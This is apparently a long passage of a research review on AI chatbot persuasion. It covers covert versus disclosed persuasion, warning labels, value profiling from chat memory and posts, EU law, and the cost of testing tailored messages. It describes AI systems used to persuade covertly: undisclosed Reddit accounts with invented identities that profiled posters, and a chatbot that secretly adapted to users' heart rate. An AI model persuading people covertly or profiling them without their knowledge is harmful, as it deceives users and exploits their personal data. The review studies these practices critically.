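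A more forceful chatbot would probably have annoyed people more. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from covert conversations and generated a second, more forceful reply to each, using the instructions for open persuasion. A model that predicts users' preferences scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher on average, and 0.76 SD higher where the forceful reply also brought up basic income. These are predictions rather than real users' reactions, but they suggest a company would risk losing more of its audience by making its chatbot more forceful.

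#### How far the result applies

Covert persuasion worked better when people were already discussing the subject. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media, and the chatbot either covertly defended social media's effects on mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, but the effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and close to zero after nine. A chatbot could therefore have more influence over users who ask it about politics, but few conversations on this platform were political. Only about 0.7% concerned the midterm elections, even though the experiment ran in the months before them.

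Several features of the main experiment probably made covert persuasion look more effective than it would be elsewhere. Opinions on basic income should be easy to move, and the researchers paid people to keep talking and gave them economic topics to discuss. Other features could have weakened the persuasion. The researchers told the chatbot to mention basic income briefly and at most once per conversation, and they had not trained the model to be especially persuasive. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information.

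The detection figures also depend on this restraint. A second model removed some closing paragraphs where the mention of basic income sounded forced, so users never saw some of the clumsiest attempts.

The covert chatbot did not tailor its arguments to people's values, so the experiment cannot show whether tailoring would have made its remarks more or less noticeable. A user planning care for her elderly father could easily take a comment about security for families as part of the conversation, but the comment might also stand out by showing her that the chatbot was keeping track of what mattered to her.

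### Warnings and labels

If people resist a chatbot because they suspect its motives, telling them about those motives should make it less persuasive. Some notices have this effect, while others make no detectable difference.

Telling people that an AI wrote a message did not detectably reduce its persuasive effect in one experiment. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Messages labeled as AI-written raised it by 0.11 points more than unlabeled ones, with a confidence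 interval from −1.73 to 1.96.

Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so the result was not due to people ignoring the label. Older participants, though, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. The experiment took place in July 2024 and used policies on which few people had firm views, so the result might differ for a divisive issue today.

Other studies of AI labels have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes one in which people judged arguments to be less persuasive with an AI label than with a human label. In another, disclosing AI authorship lowered people's opinion of the source's competence but not their intention to use its advice.

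#### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warnings of political bias can make ChatGPT less effective at correcting economic misconceptions. Telling people that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts made no detectable difference, though the published estimates don't rule out a reduction in persuasion of up to about 17%. Telling people that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed reduced persuasion by 23%. The strongest warning, which reduced it by 28%, added true details linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with that party and a photograph of him with one of its leading politicians.

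In the transcripts, people who saw the strongest warning resisted by writing more and arguing back more than the control group, with little sign that they dismissed the chatbot or lost interest. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (by 0.20 SD) and trusted AI chatbots slightly less (by 0.10 SD). As the theory of persuasion knowledge predicts, suspicion about the source led people to examine the argument more critically and lowered their opinion of the source.

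#### Telling people that a chatbot can have an agenda

A broader warning worked even better in two experiments with 3,208 Americans (Orchinik and Rand, 2026, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*). The researchers told some participants that people can prompt chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and that chatbots may present information selectively. Everyone then talked with a chatbot that argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political topics. The warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 59%).

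Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue. This had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning, perhaps because the side becomes obvious after a few messages. Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could have been due to chance.

Across the experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by an average of 2.06 points on a 0–100 scale, which sounds less dramatic than "about half." No group discussed a neutral topic, so the change without a warning may include some random drift as well as persuasion. The comparison between people who did and did not see the warning is sound, but "about half" is only a rough estimate of how much of the chatbot's persuasive effect the warning removed.

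| What the notice told people | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|
| An expert AI model wrote this message | None detectable |
| This advert seems to suit your personality | None detectable in ratings of the advert |
| AI may be biased despite efforts to prevent it | None detectable |
| ChatGPT's training data lean towards the other party | 23% |
| The same, with details linking OpenAI's chief executive to that party | 28% |
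| Chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may select their evidence | About 46% |

The experiments used different topics and measures, so their percentages can't be used to rank the warnings precisely. But the notices that worked gave people a reason to think the chatbot might favour one side. A label that names an AI as the author doesn't show who wanted the message or why, and many people may assume that a machine has no stake in the matter. The notice that chatbots can have instructions to manipulate raises the possibility of deliberate manipulation, whereas the mild notice describes bias as a problem developers are trying to correct.

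The successful warnings may also have weakened what makes chatbots persuasive. Chatbots seem to change minds mainly by supplying large amounts of information, and people are poor at telling which of it is false. A user who has just read that a chatbot may select its evidence has a reason to discount all of that information. This could explain why people resisted after a warning, while participants in the open conversation about basic income recognised the attempt to persuade them and still moved a long way. People can recognise that a chatbot is trying to persuade them without realising that it may be leaving out opposing evidence.

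On this account, telling users that a chatbot has chosen arguments to suit their values would have less effect than telling them who wrote its instructions and what that person wants. None of these experiments compared the two notices in a conversation.

Warnings can make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT truthfully corrected misconceptions, and the warnings left more people with mistaken beliefs. The strongest warning reduced the share who completely gave up their misconception from 34.4% to 22.1%. In both studies, the warnings appeared just before a single conversation, but someone who sees the same notice every time they open a chatbot may stop reading it within a week.

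### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where people award a delta to a commenter who changes their mind. They did not tell users about the experiment or that AI wrote the comments. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that the accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply.

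For the personalised replies, one model examined the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Other models then used these guesses to write the reply. The generic replies drew only on the post. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

| Source of the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
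|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI replies were far more successful than human ones, but the comparison was not randomised. The AI accounts answered only posts that required no recent knowledge, and a model picked each reply from 16 drafts. The researchers also dropped more than half of the posts from the analysis because users had deleted them.

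The experiment randomly assigned personalised or generic replies, and the results differed by about one percentage point. If the groups were of similar size, the margin of error on that difference is about eight points either way. The profiling therefore had no detectable benefit, although it was among the most intrusive parts of the experiment.

The researchers reported that no user raised concerns during the experiment that AI might have written the comments. The accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. Campaign organizers who looked only at deltas, karma and complaints would have concluded that users were happy with the conversations.

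The researchers disclosed the experiment to the forum's moderators, who told its members in April 2025. Many became angry, particularly because some accounts had used invented identities. The moderators pointed out that the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and they complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the university later issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results in a journal.

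This was a backlash against the source. Nobody later asked the people who had awarded deltas whether they still held their new opinions, so the case is not evidence that they changed their minds back. It is also unclear how much of the anger was about profiling, because users learned at the same time about the AI authorship, the invented identities and the lack of consent. A chatbot that identified itself and asked permission to use someone's past posts might have provoked much less anger.

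This kind of backlash is hard to predict because its timing varies. The covert chatbot in the basic income experiment slightly reduced goodwill while people were using it, but the Reddit accounts seemed to have no such effect until the disclosure. A company that tests a tailored chatbot for a few weeks could find that users like it, then face a scandal when a journalist publishes the chatbot's instructions.

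Fear of scandal also restrains some persuaders more than others. Reddit moderators could complain to the University of Zurich because the researchers had identified themselves. An anonymous political operation could have deleted its accounts and opened new ones, leaving users suspicious of Reddit and each other.

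## What an agent would need to know about a person

To tailor an argument to someone's values, an agent would need to know which values the person puts first, whether any of them are relevant to the issue, and what the person already knows about the issue. The AI accounts on Reddit guessed details about each poster, such as age and politics, but these are not values.

A profile can describe a person's values correctly and still not explain their position on a particular issue. A nurse who has valued loyalty all her life may oppose a congestion charge only because her shift starts before the first bus. An agent might learn more by asking her why she opposes it than by consulting her profile.

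### Where a value profile can come from

| Source | What it reveals | Cost to the persuader | Whether the person knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How the person rates general values | Up to half an hour of each person's time | Yes, though perhaps not what the answers are for |
| Questions in conversation | Values, reasons and objections on this issue | A few turns, during which some people leave | They know what they said, but not always how the agent uses it |
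| Stored chat memory | Facts, plans, preferences and feelings from earlier chats | Very little for the chatbot's owner, but few others have access | Often not, unless they check the stored entries |
| Voter and consumer files | Age, address, purchases and sometimes party | The price of the file | Seldom |
| Posts and other online traces | Opinions and interests, and party by inference | Little, once someone has collected the text | Seldom |
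| Heart rate and pupil size | Changes in bodily state, but no values | A sensor on every listener | They know about the device, but not always about this use |

A questionnaire is the most direct source of information about a person. The version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) has 30 questions, six for each foundation, plus two that catch inattentive respondents. Longer surveys are expensive. The intake survey in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) asked about personality, habits and circumstances and took a median of 26 minutes. At the study's rate of $20 an hour, profiling a million voters this way would cost a campaign almost $9 million.

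The five scores also contain less information than five unrelated scores would. Among 1,282 Norwegians, people who scored high on loyalty tended to score high on authority and purity too, with correlations of .64 to .67, and care and fairness correlated at .61. The questionnaire therefore distinguishes people who lean towards different clusters better than it distinguishes people who favor loyalty from people who favor authority. An agent choosing between a loyalty frame and an authority frame would often be relying on small differences in scores.

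### Why party is a poor guide to one person's values

Two groups can differ clearly on average even though most of their members' scores overlap. Suppose conservatives score half a standard deviation higher than liberals on loyalty, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. An agent that assumes every conservative is above the midpoint between the two averages, and every liberal below it, would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the gap were a full standard deviation, which is large for a psychological difference, the agent would be right 69% of the time.

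An agent that correctly guesses that someone scores high on purity still doesn't know whether that person ranks purity above care. Most conservatives in the American climate experiments put care first. The Norwegians likewise scored 5 to 7 points lower on loyalty, authority and purity than on care and fairness, on scales from 6 to 36.

An agent may also have to guess a person's party. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o infer whether people were Republicans or Democrats from their posts on Reddit and the debating site Debate.org. Using only posts on non-political subjects, the model scored about 0.80 on Reddit and 0.69 on Debate.org, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Posts about religion were nearly as revealing as posts about politics on Debate.org, while posts about sport, music and films revealed less.

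These results show how much people reveal without mentioning politics, but the Reddit figure probably overstates how well the method works. Lee and colleagues chose users whose comments had been popular in a Republican or Democratic forum, so the model was classifying committed partisans, and many voters would be harder to classify.

Errors compound when an agent guesses a person's party and then infers their values from it. Suppose the agent gets the party right for 80% of people, and that 60% of each party's members put that party's typical value first, as do 20% of the other party's members. An argument based on the guessed party's typical value would then fit 52% of people (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%), well below the accuracy that openly political tailoring needed in the non-profit experiment.

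Commercial voter files contain errors, even about ethnicity. They rarely record people's values directly, so a campaign has to infer those values from purchases, neighbourhood or party.

### Reading values and personality from conversation

Conversation gives a model more information about a person. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a friendly AI companion for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each about work, friends, games and anything else on their minds. A model then predicted each person's answers to a 57-question values survey, and the researchers compared the predicted scores with the person's own on 19 values.

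On a six-point scale, the model's scores matched self-reported scores exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Random guessing would match exactly about 17% of the time and come within one point at most half the time. The inferred and self-reported scores correlated at about .58. A month of chat evidently reveals something about a person's values, but a sample of 20 is too small to show precisely how much.

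The model overestimated how much people valued independence of thought and action, and underestimated how much they valued tradition. A persuader relying on the model might therefore overlook the listeners most likely to respond to an argument from tradition.

The model also underrated values that people had not mentioned. One man rated the importance of his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought it up. When he read the model's explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. A persuasive chatbot could exploit such doubt by telling people what they value and then basing its arguments on those values.

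People's own answers can be inaccurate too. One participant admitted to misreading some of the survey questions, and another said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle. When participants compared the two profiles without knowing which was which, a quarter of them thought the model's described them better. People also present themselves differently in different relationships, a difficulty that *Value Faces* (2026) examines. A woman may talk about ambition to her colleagues and duty to her sister, and a chatbot that helps with her job applications will mostly receive evidence of her ambition.

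Results for personality are much weaker. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested three models on interviews with 555 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. No correlation between a model's scores and people's own questionnaire answers exceeded .27. If the scores followed a bell curve, a model with a correlation of .27 would correctly pick which of two people scored higher about 59% of the time.

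The models usually gave nearly the same scores when they reread an interview, so an operator who checked only for consistency would have thought them reliable. The questionnaire had only ten questions, so its scores were noisy, which probably lowered the correlations. Personality also differs from values, and newer models may assess both better.

### What chatbots remember

A company that runs a chatbot may not need to ask users about themselves, because the chatbot already saves information about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their own data and donated it. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the 2,050 memory entries in these histories, and ChatGPT had created the rest on its own.

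About half of the entries (52%) contained psychological information, such as a wish, a belief or a fear of failing at a big career decision. About 7% contained data that EU law treats as especially sensitive, most often about health, and 54% of the users had at least one such entry. OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive details unprompted. These percentages are approximate because a model classified the entries, and its labels matched those of human checkers about 74% of the time.

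Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the memory entries came directly from what the user had said. The entries are therefore a fairly faithful record of the conversations, but the conversations may not be representative of the person. Users can read and delete the entries, although those who never asked for them may not think to look.

#### Election answers with memory on and off

A chatbot's memory of a user can change its political answers even when nobody has told it to persuade. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a Princeton University audit of 160 American users in the last days before the midterms, from 31 October to 3 November. The users lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races.

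A browser extension put the same questions to each person's own ChatGPT account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, so the repeats helped the researchers distinguish personalisation from ordinary variation. Two AI judges, which were not told which answers were personalised, rated each one from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

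With memory on, ChatGPT's answers leaned 0.10 SD further towards the user's own party. A personalised and an unpersonalised answer also differed in slant by 0.12 SD more than two unpersonalised answers did, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. ChatGPT gave an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, as the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources.

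These preliminary results show that stored conversations contain enough political information to shift answers slightly. The audit did not measure whether the shift changed anyone's opinion. The shift was also towards what people already thought, whereas a persuader would use the same information to argue for something they did not yet accept. The effect of personal data may be a little larger than the audit measured, since ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

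#### Five days of personalised advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether giving a chatbot personal data makes people more receptive over time. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a summary of each person's intake survey, another's had summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a control group's had neither.

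People who used either personalised chatbot clearly noticed the personalisation, rating the chatbot 0.67 to 0.79 SD higher than the control group rated theirs on how well it knew them and adapted to them. But they felt no closer to it than the control group did to theirs, and found it no more or less creepy. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose in all three groups over the days of the study.

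After the first session, people with personalised chatbots were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group, by 0.41 SD in the survey group and 0.35 SD in the memory group. The researchers suggest reactance, since a stranger who already knows about your life may seem presumptuous. That cannot explain the result in the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The instructions that told both personalised chatbots how to tailor their replies may have made the advice worse or more awkward. The survey group's gap had roughly halved by the fifth day.

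Memory may also help a chatbot collect more personal data without people feeling that they are confiding more. The number of personal details people disclosed rose faster in the memory group than in the control group, although the two groups rated their conversations as equally intimate. The average difference was small (3.34 details against 3.04) and just missed statistical significance.

### Whether models ask before they argue

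An agent without a profile of someone can ask them questions. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's reasoning model o3 asks questions when it needs to. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what other people know and want, and planning with it means finding these things out to influence people.

In the researchers' game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three outcomes, such as the safety of AI systems and the speed of their development, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them and starts out preferring a different proposal. Revealing two particular facts will persuade the target, but revealing everything will lead the target to choose the third proposal, so the persuader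 has to know what to leave out.

The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in half of the games, and had to find out in the other half.

| Target | o3, had to find out | o3, could see | Humans, had to find out | Humans, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that responded only to relevant facts | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People playing a role with assigned preferences | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
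| People with their own preferences | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When the target was a program, o3 did no better than chance unless it could see the target's preferences. It asked about five questions per game, but it also revealed about five facts, twice as many as the human persuaders. The program answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a persuader who talked too much before learning enough would lose.

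With real people, o3 almost stopped asking questions. It asked role-players 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted, and asked people with their own preferences 0.6, yet it persuaded about half of them. People often volunteered what they wanted, and they accepted arguments that would not have persuaded the program. This fits the earlier evidence that chatbots persuade largely by supplying information. A model that succeeds without asking also has little reason to ask, which may help explain why the chatbot in the transgender-rights experiment kept returning to fairness.

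The last row of the table is more encouraging for tailoring. When o3 could see people's preferences and knowledge, its success rate rose from 43% to 94%. But these figures come from 23 and 18 games, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. The game also rewards selective disclosure more than an ordinary conversation would, because the persuader is the target's only source of new facts.

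Moore and colleagues excluded 224 of the 370 completed games in which people had their own preferences, because the person's first choice did not match their survey answers. The two matched in only 39% of games, while picking at random among the three proposals would have produced a match about a third of the time. Confusion must explain part of this, since half of the role-players also failed the check with their preferences in front of them. But the survey asked about the exact outcomes at stake, and a general value such as loyalty would probably predict a choice less well because it is less closely tied to a particular policy.

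### Signals from the body

Heart rate and pupil size might show how someone is reacting to an argument, though they cannot reveal that the person values loyalty. *Sensed but Not Told* describes an experiment in which 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the participants had chosen. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received measures of how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, and was instructed to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

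Participants did not know about this during the first two of their four conversations. In those two, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them. Opinions hardened in six conversations with the signals and six without.

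These are large differences for such a small study, but they do not show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. The version without signals also lacked the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in 99.6% of comparisons when the model had both signals and instructions, 15.1% when it had only the instructions and 2.8% when it had only the signals. The chatbot with signals also asked fewer questions and made more flat statements, which might have been more persuasive regardless of the signals. A study could test whether the data mattered by giving some participants' chatbots the same instructions but another person's heart rate.

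After the researchers told participants about the sensing, its advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but they found no corresponding change in how far opinions moved. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings. After the disclosure, one participant knew that the chatbot was using his signals but "couldn't really tell" what it did with them.

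### What European law allows

The European Union restricts value profiling through three laws, none of which governed the AI texting in the US midterms.

#### Data about beliefs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has manifestly made public. Political and religious non-profit bodies may also use data about their members and regular contacts, within limits. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition extends to data that reveal such things indirectly, so it still applies if a company infers someone's religion instead of asking.

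Value scores are harder to classify. A statement such as "Family comes first" is personal data if a company stores it with someone's name, but it doesn't reveal a particular religion or party. A full profile with high scores for purity and authority might well reveal one. The protection this data gets therefore depends partly on how much information an agent has combined.

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR and the AI Act in November 2025. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act amendments in May 2026, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the two proposals had "diverged sharply".

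#### Targeted political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) sets stricter rules for political advertising. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2024), it entered into force on 9 April 2024 and applies from 10 October 2025, apart from a few provisions that applied earlier. An online political advertiser may use personal data for targeting only if it meets all of these conditions, as Osborne Clarke lists them:

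- The advertiser or platform collected the data from the person concerned.
- The person gave explicit and separate consent to their use for political advertising.
- Any profiling leaves out the GDPR's special categories, which include political opinions and religious beliefs.
- The person is not known to be at least one year below voting age.

The third condition applies even if the person consents. Pulse Z, a European news outlet, concludes that building a legal database of potential voters has become nearly impossible in practice. A campaign could not buy a consumer file and infer values from it, because the data would not have come from the voters.

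PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* notes that the regulation does not cover views that people express in a personal capacity or political content under editorial responsibility. It is less clear whether a chatbot's replies count as political advertising. Suppose a woman in Lyon tells a party's chatbot that she is Catholic and that her family comes first. If the replies do count, the party may not use her religion to profile her, and it needs her separate consent to use the remark about her family for targeting, even though she volunteered both facts.

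If she says the same to a general-purpose chatbot while asking about a carbon tax, and no political actor has paid for or arranged its answer, the answer is probably not political advertising. Only the GDPR would then limit what the company may do with her remarks. A chatbot that adapts within one conversation and stores nothing afterwards still processes her data, but she would find it very hard to learn how it used her remarks.

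#### Manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. For the ban to apply, a system must meet every part of a long test:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
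4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. Amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a legislation tracker. Fazlioglu writes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the agreed changes kept the Act's overall structure and risk-based approach.

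Most values-tailored persuasion would easily pass this test. An honest argument that a carbon tax protects families deceives nobody, even if an agent chose it because the listener had mentioned her children. A chatbot that concealed its sponsor or secretly read her pulse would be closer to failing, but a regulator would have to show that it impaired her ability to decide and was likely to cause significant harm. Either would be hard to show if her opinion of the tax had changed by only a few points.

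## How much testing a tailored agent would need

If an agent has a profile showing that a woman puts her family first, it still has to choose among many arguments about family. It could tell her that a carbon tax would give her children cleaner air, or that the rebate would help with household bills. Her profile doesn't show which argument would persuade her, or whether either would work better than a plain account of what the tax costs and achieves. Finding out requires testing all three messages on people and seeing how they react.

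### Why past results are a poor guide

A persuader might hope to avoid testing by relying on what has worked before. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 30 meta-analyses, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis examined one choice that writers face, such as whether to tell a story or how much evidence to give. The typical difference between two versions of a message was about r = .10, or 5 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. This figure compares two persuasive messages with each other, so they could both have worked even though the difference was small.

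The results also varied widely. In 28 of the 30 meta-analyses, the 95% prediction interval included both gains and losses from choosing the version that usually does better. The median lower and upper limits were −.16 and .37. On the same scale, a writer who chose that version could lose about 8 points or gain about 20.

Knowing more about the situation did not make the choice of argument much safer. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 93 average effects for particular kinds of audience or message, and 90 had prediction intervals that included both gains and losses. So did 211 of the 214 average effects for combinations of two such conditions. A value profile is also a fact about the audience, so there is little reason to assume that knowing it would settle which argument to use. However, only half of the 30 choices had enough studies for this analysis, and audience conditions such as sex reveal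 much less about a person than a values questionnaire does.

Of the 30 choices, cultural tailoring is closest to values-tailored persuasion. Its average advantage over an untailored message was r = .073, or just under 4 points. If its true effects follow a bell curve, the tailored message would do worse about three times in ten.

Giving more evidence was one of the two choices with a reliably positive interval, with an average of r = .225. This fits the finding that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information. A persuader with no money for testing would probably do better by adding evidence than by guessing the audience's values.

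### What campaigns have learned from their own tests

Political campaigns have tested adverts on voters for years, but they usually keep the results private. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses an archive from Swayable, a company that tests adverts in online surveys. The archive contains 146 experiments from 2018 and 2020 on 617 video adverts for Democratic candidates or against Republican ones, with more than 500,000 respondents. The campaigns could not choose which results to release, so the archive avoids the usual bias towards successes.

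| Elections | People per advert | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation of the adverts' true effects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 479 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 348 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 717 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The differences between adverts were small in points but large relative to the average effect. An advert one standard deviation better than average was roughly 50% more effective, which would matter to a campaign planning to show it to millions of people.

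Hewitt and colleagues found no rule for predicting which adverts would do well. Research assistants rated the adverts on features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts, but the features that predicted success changed from one set of elections to another. Only pushiness had a consistent link with how favourably people saw the candidate, and no feature had a consistent link with how they intended to vote. Pushier adverts did better, the opposite of what reactance theory suggests. However, the assistants often disagreed about which adverts were pushy, and pushy adverts may have differed from the others in many ways.

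Luke Hewitt's doctoral thesis, *What's at stake in political messaging?*, reports a similar problem with moral reframing, where the differences the theory predicts between audiences did not appear reliably across issues. Intuition may be no better a guide to what will persuade an audience. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that young, highly political campaign staff mistake what persuades them for what would persuade swing voters.

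### How many people a test needs

The number of people needed depends on how much their answers vary and how small a difference the researchers want to detect:

people per group ≈ 16 × variance ÷ difference²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

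Suppose researchers compare two frames for the same policy on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. To detect a difference of 1 point, they need 16 × 25² ÷ 1², or 10,000 people for each frame. They need fewer if they also ask everyone for a rating beforehand. If that rating has a correlation of 0.8 with the final one, it accounts for 64% of the variance (0.8²), so they need 36% as many people, or 3,600 per frame.

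Testing whether the better frame depends on a person's values takes many more people, because researchers have to estimate one frame's advantage over the other in each audience and then compare the two estimates, which both contain random error. The added error doubles the number of people needed in each combination of frame and audience.

| Question | People per group | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
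| Is one frame 1 point better than another, without a prior rating? | 10,000 | 2 | 20,000 |
| The same, with a prior rating | 3,600 | 2 | 7,200 |
| Does tailoring add 0.43 points, with a prior rating? | 19,500 | 2 | 39,000 |
| Does a frame's advantage differ by 1 point between two audiences, with a prior rating? | 7,200 | 4 | 28,800 |
| The same precision for five frames and five audiences | 7,200 | 25 | 180,000 |

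Hewitt and colleagues estimate, based on what practitioners told them, that testing an advert costs $2.50 per person. At that price, the last test would cost $450,000 for one policy. Testing a ten-minute chat would probably cost more than testing a short video. Some audiences are also hard to find. If one adult in ten puts purity first, finding the 36,000 people for that audience's five groups would require giving a questionnaire to 360,000.

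The number of people a test needs depends on the size of the difference it is meant to detect. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used the 81.2% increase in odds from the GPT-4 debate experiment, converted it to 0.33 SD, and calculated that they needed about 146 people per group. But the 81.2% increase includes GPT-4's advantage over a human, so researchers who used it to plan a test of tailoring alone would recruit far too few people. Detecting a gain of 0.43 points would require about 54,000 people per group if participants gave no prior rating.

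#### Choosing a message takes fewer people than proving a difference

A campaign choosing between two frames can use the one that did better in the test, without statistical proof that it is better. With 450 people per frame and a prior rating, a frame that is truly 1 point better will score higher about 84% of the time. Twenty-five groups of that size would take 11,250 people. Picking the best of five frames is less reliable than picking the better of two, but choosing the wrong one makes little difference when the frames are nearly equal.

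The campaign should then test its choices on new people, giving some the tailored messages and others the best untailored one. Detecting an overall gain of 1 point takes another 7,200 people. At $2.50 per person, the two stages together would cost about $46,000, roughly a tenth as much as the full test.

The second stage matters because the message that scores best in a test usually does so partly by luck. Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjustment for a prior rating. In an archive like the one for the 2020 presidential race, an advert that tested 1 point above average would really be only about a quarter of a point above average. Choosing the best of five messages for each of five audiences creates five opportunities for chance results to exaggerate the benefit of tailoring.

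### The experiment that learned which advert suits whom

Ben Tappin and four colleagues used this two-stage approach in 2022 and published the results in 2023. According to MIT News' *Study*, more than 23,000 Americans took part in the first stage. Some read basic information about an immigration bill or universal basic income, while others watched one of many video adverts about the policy. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on the results to predict which advert would work best on a person with given characteristics.

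In the second stage, they randomly assigned more than 5,000 people to the basic information or to one of three strategies:

- an advert the model chose for that person, using between one and four characteristics
- the advert that had done best overall in the first stage
- an advert picked at random

Targeting adverts by a single characteristic, such as party, was 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best advert. This is a fair measure of the gain from tailoring because the comparison group saw the best advert. The gain was much smaller for chatbots, where adding personal information increased persuasion by 0.43 points, or about 5%.

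The size of the gain depended heavily on the subject. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that targeted immigration messages were more than twice as persuasive as the single best message. In another experiment, where the campaign could choose which issues to raise with each person, targeting did slightly worse than showing everyone one well-tested advert, but better than untested adverts. Even a 70% advantage would add only 1.4 points if the best advert moved opinion by 2 points.

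#### Why more characteristics did not help

Adding other characteristics, such as age or moral values, brought no further gain. One likely reason is that the characteristics overlap. For example, knowing that someone is a Republican already helps predict their ideology and values.

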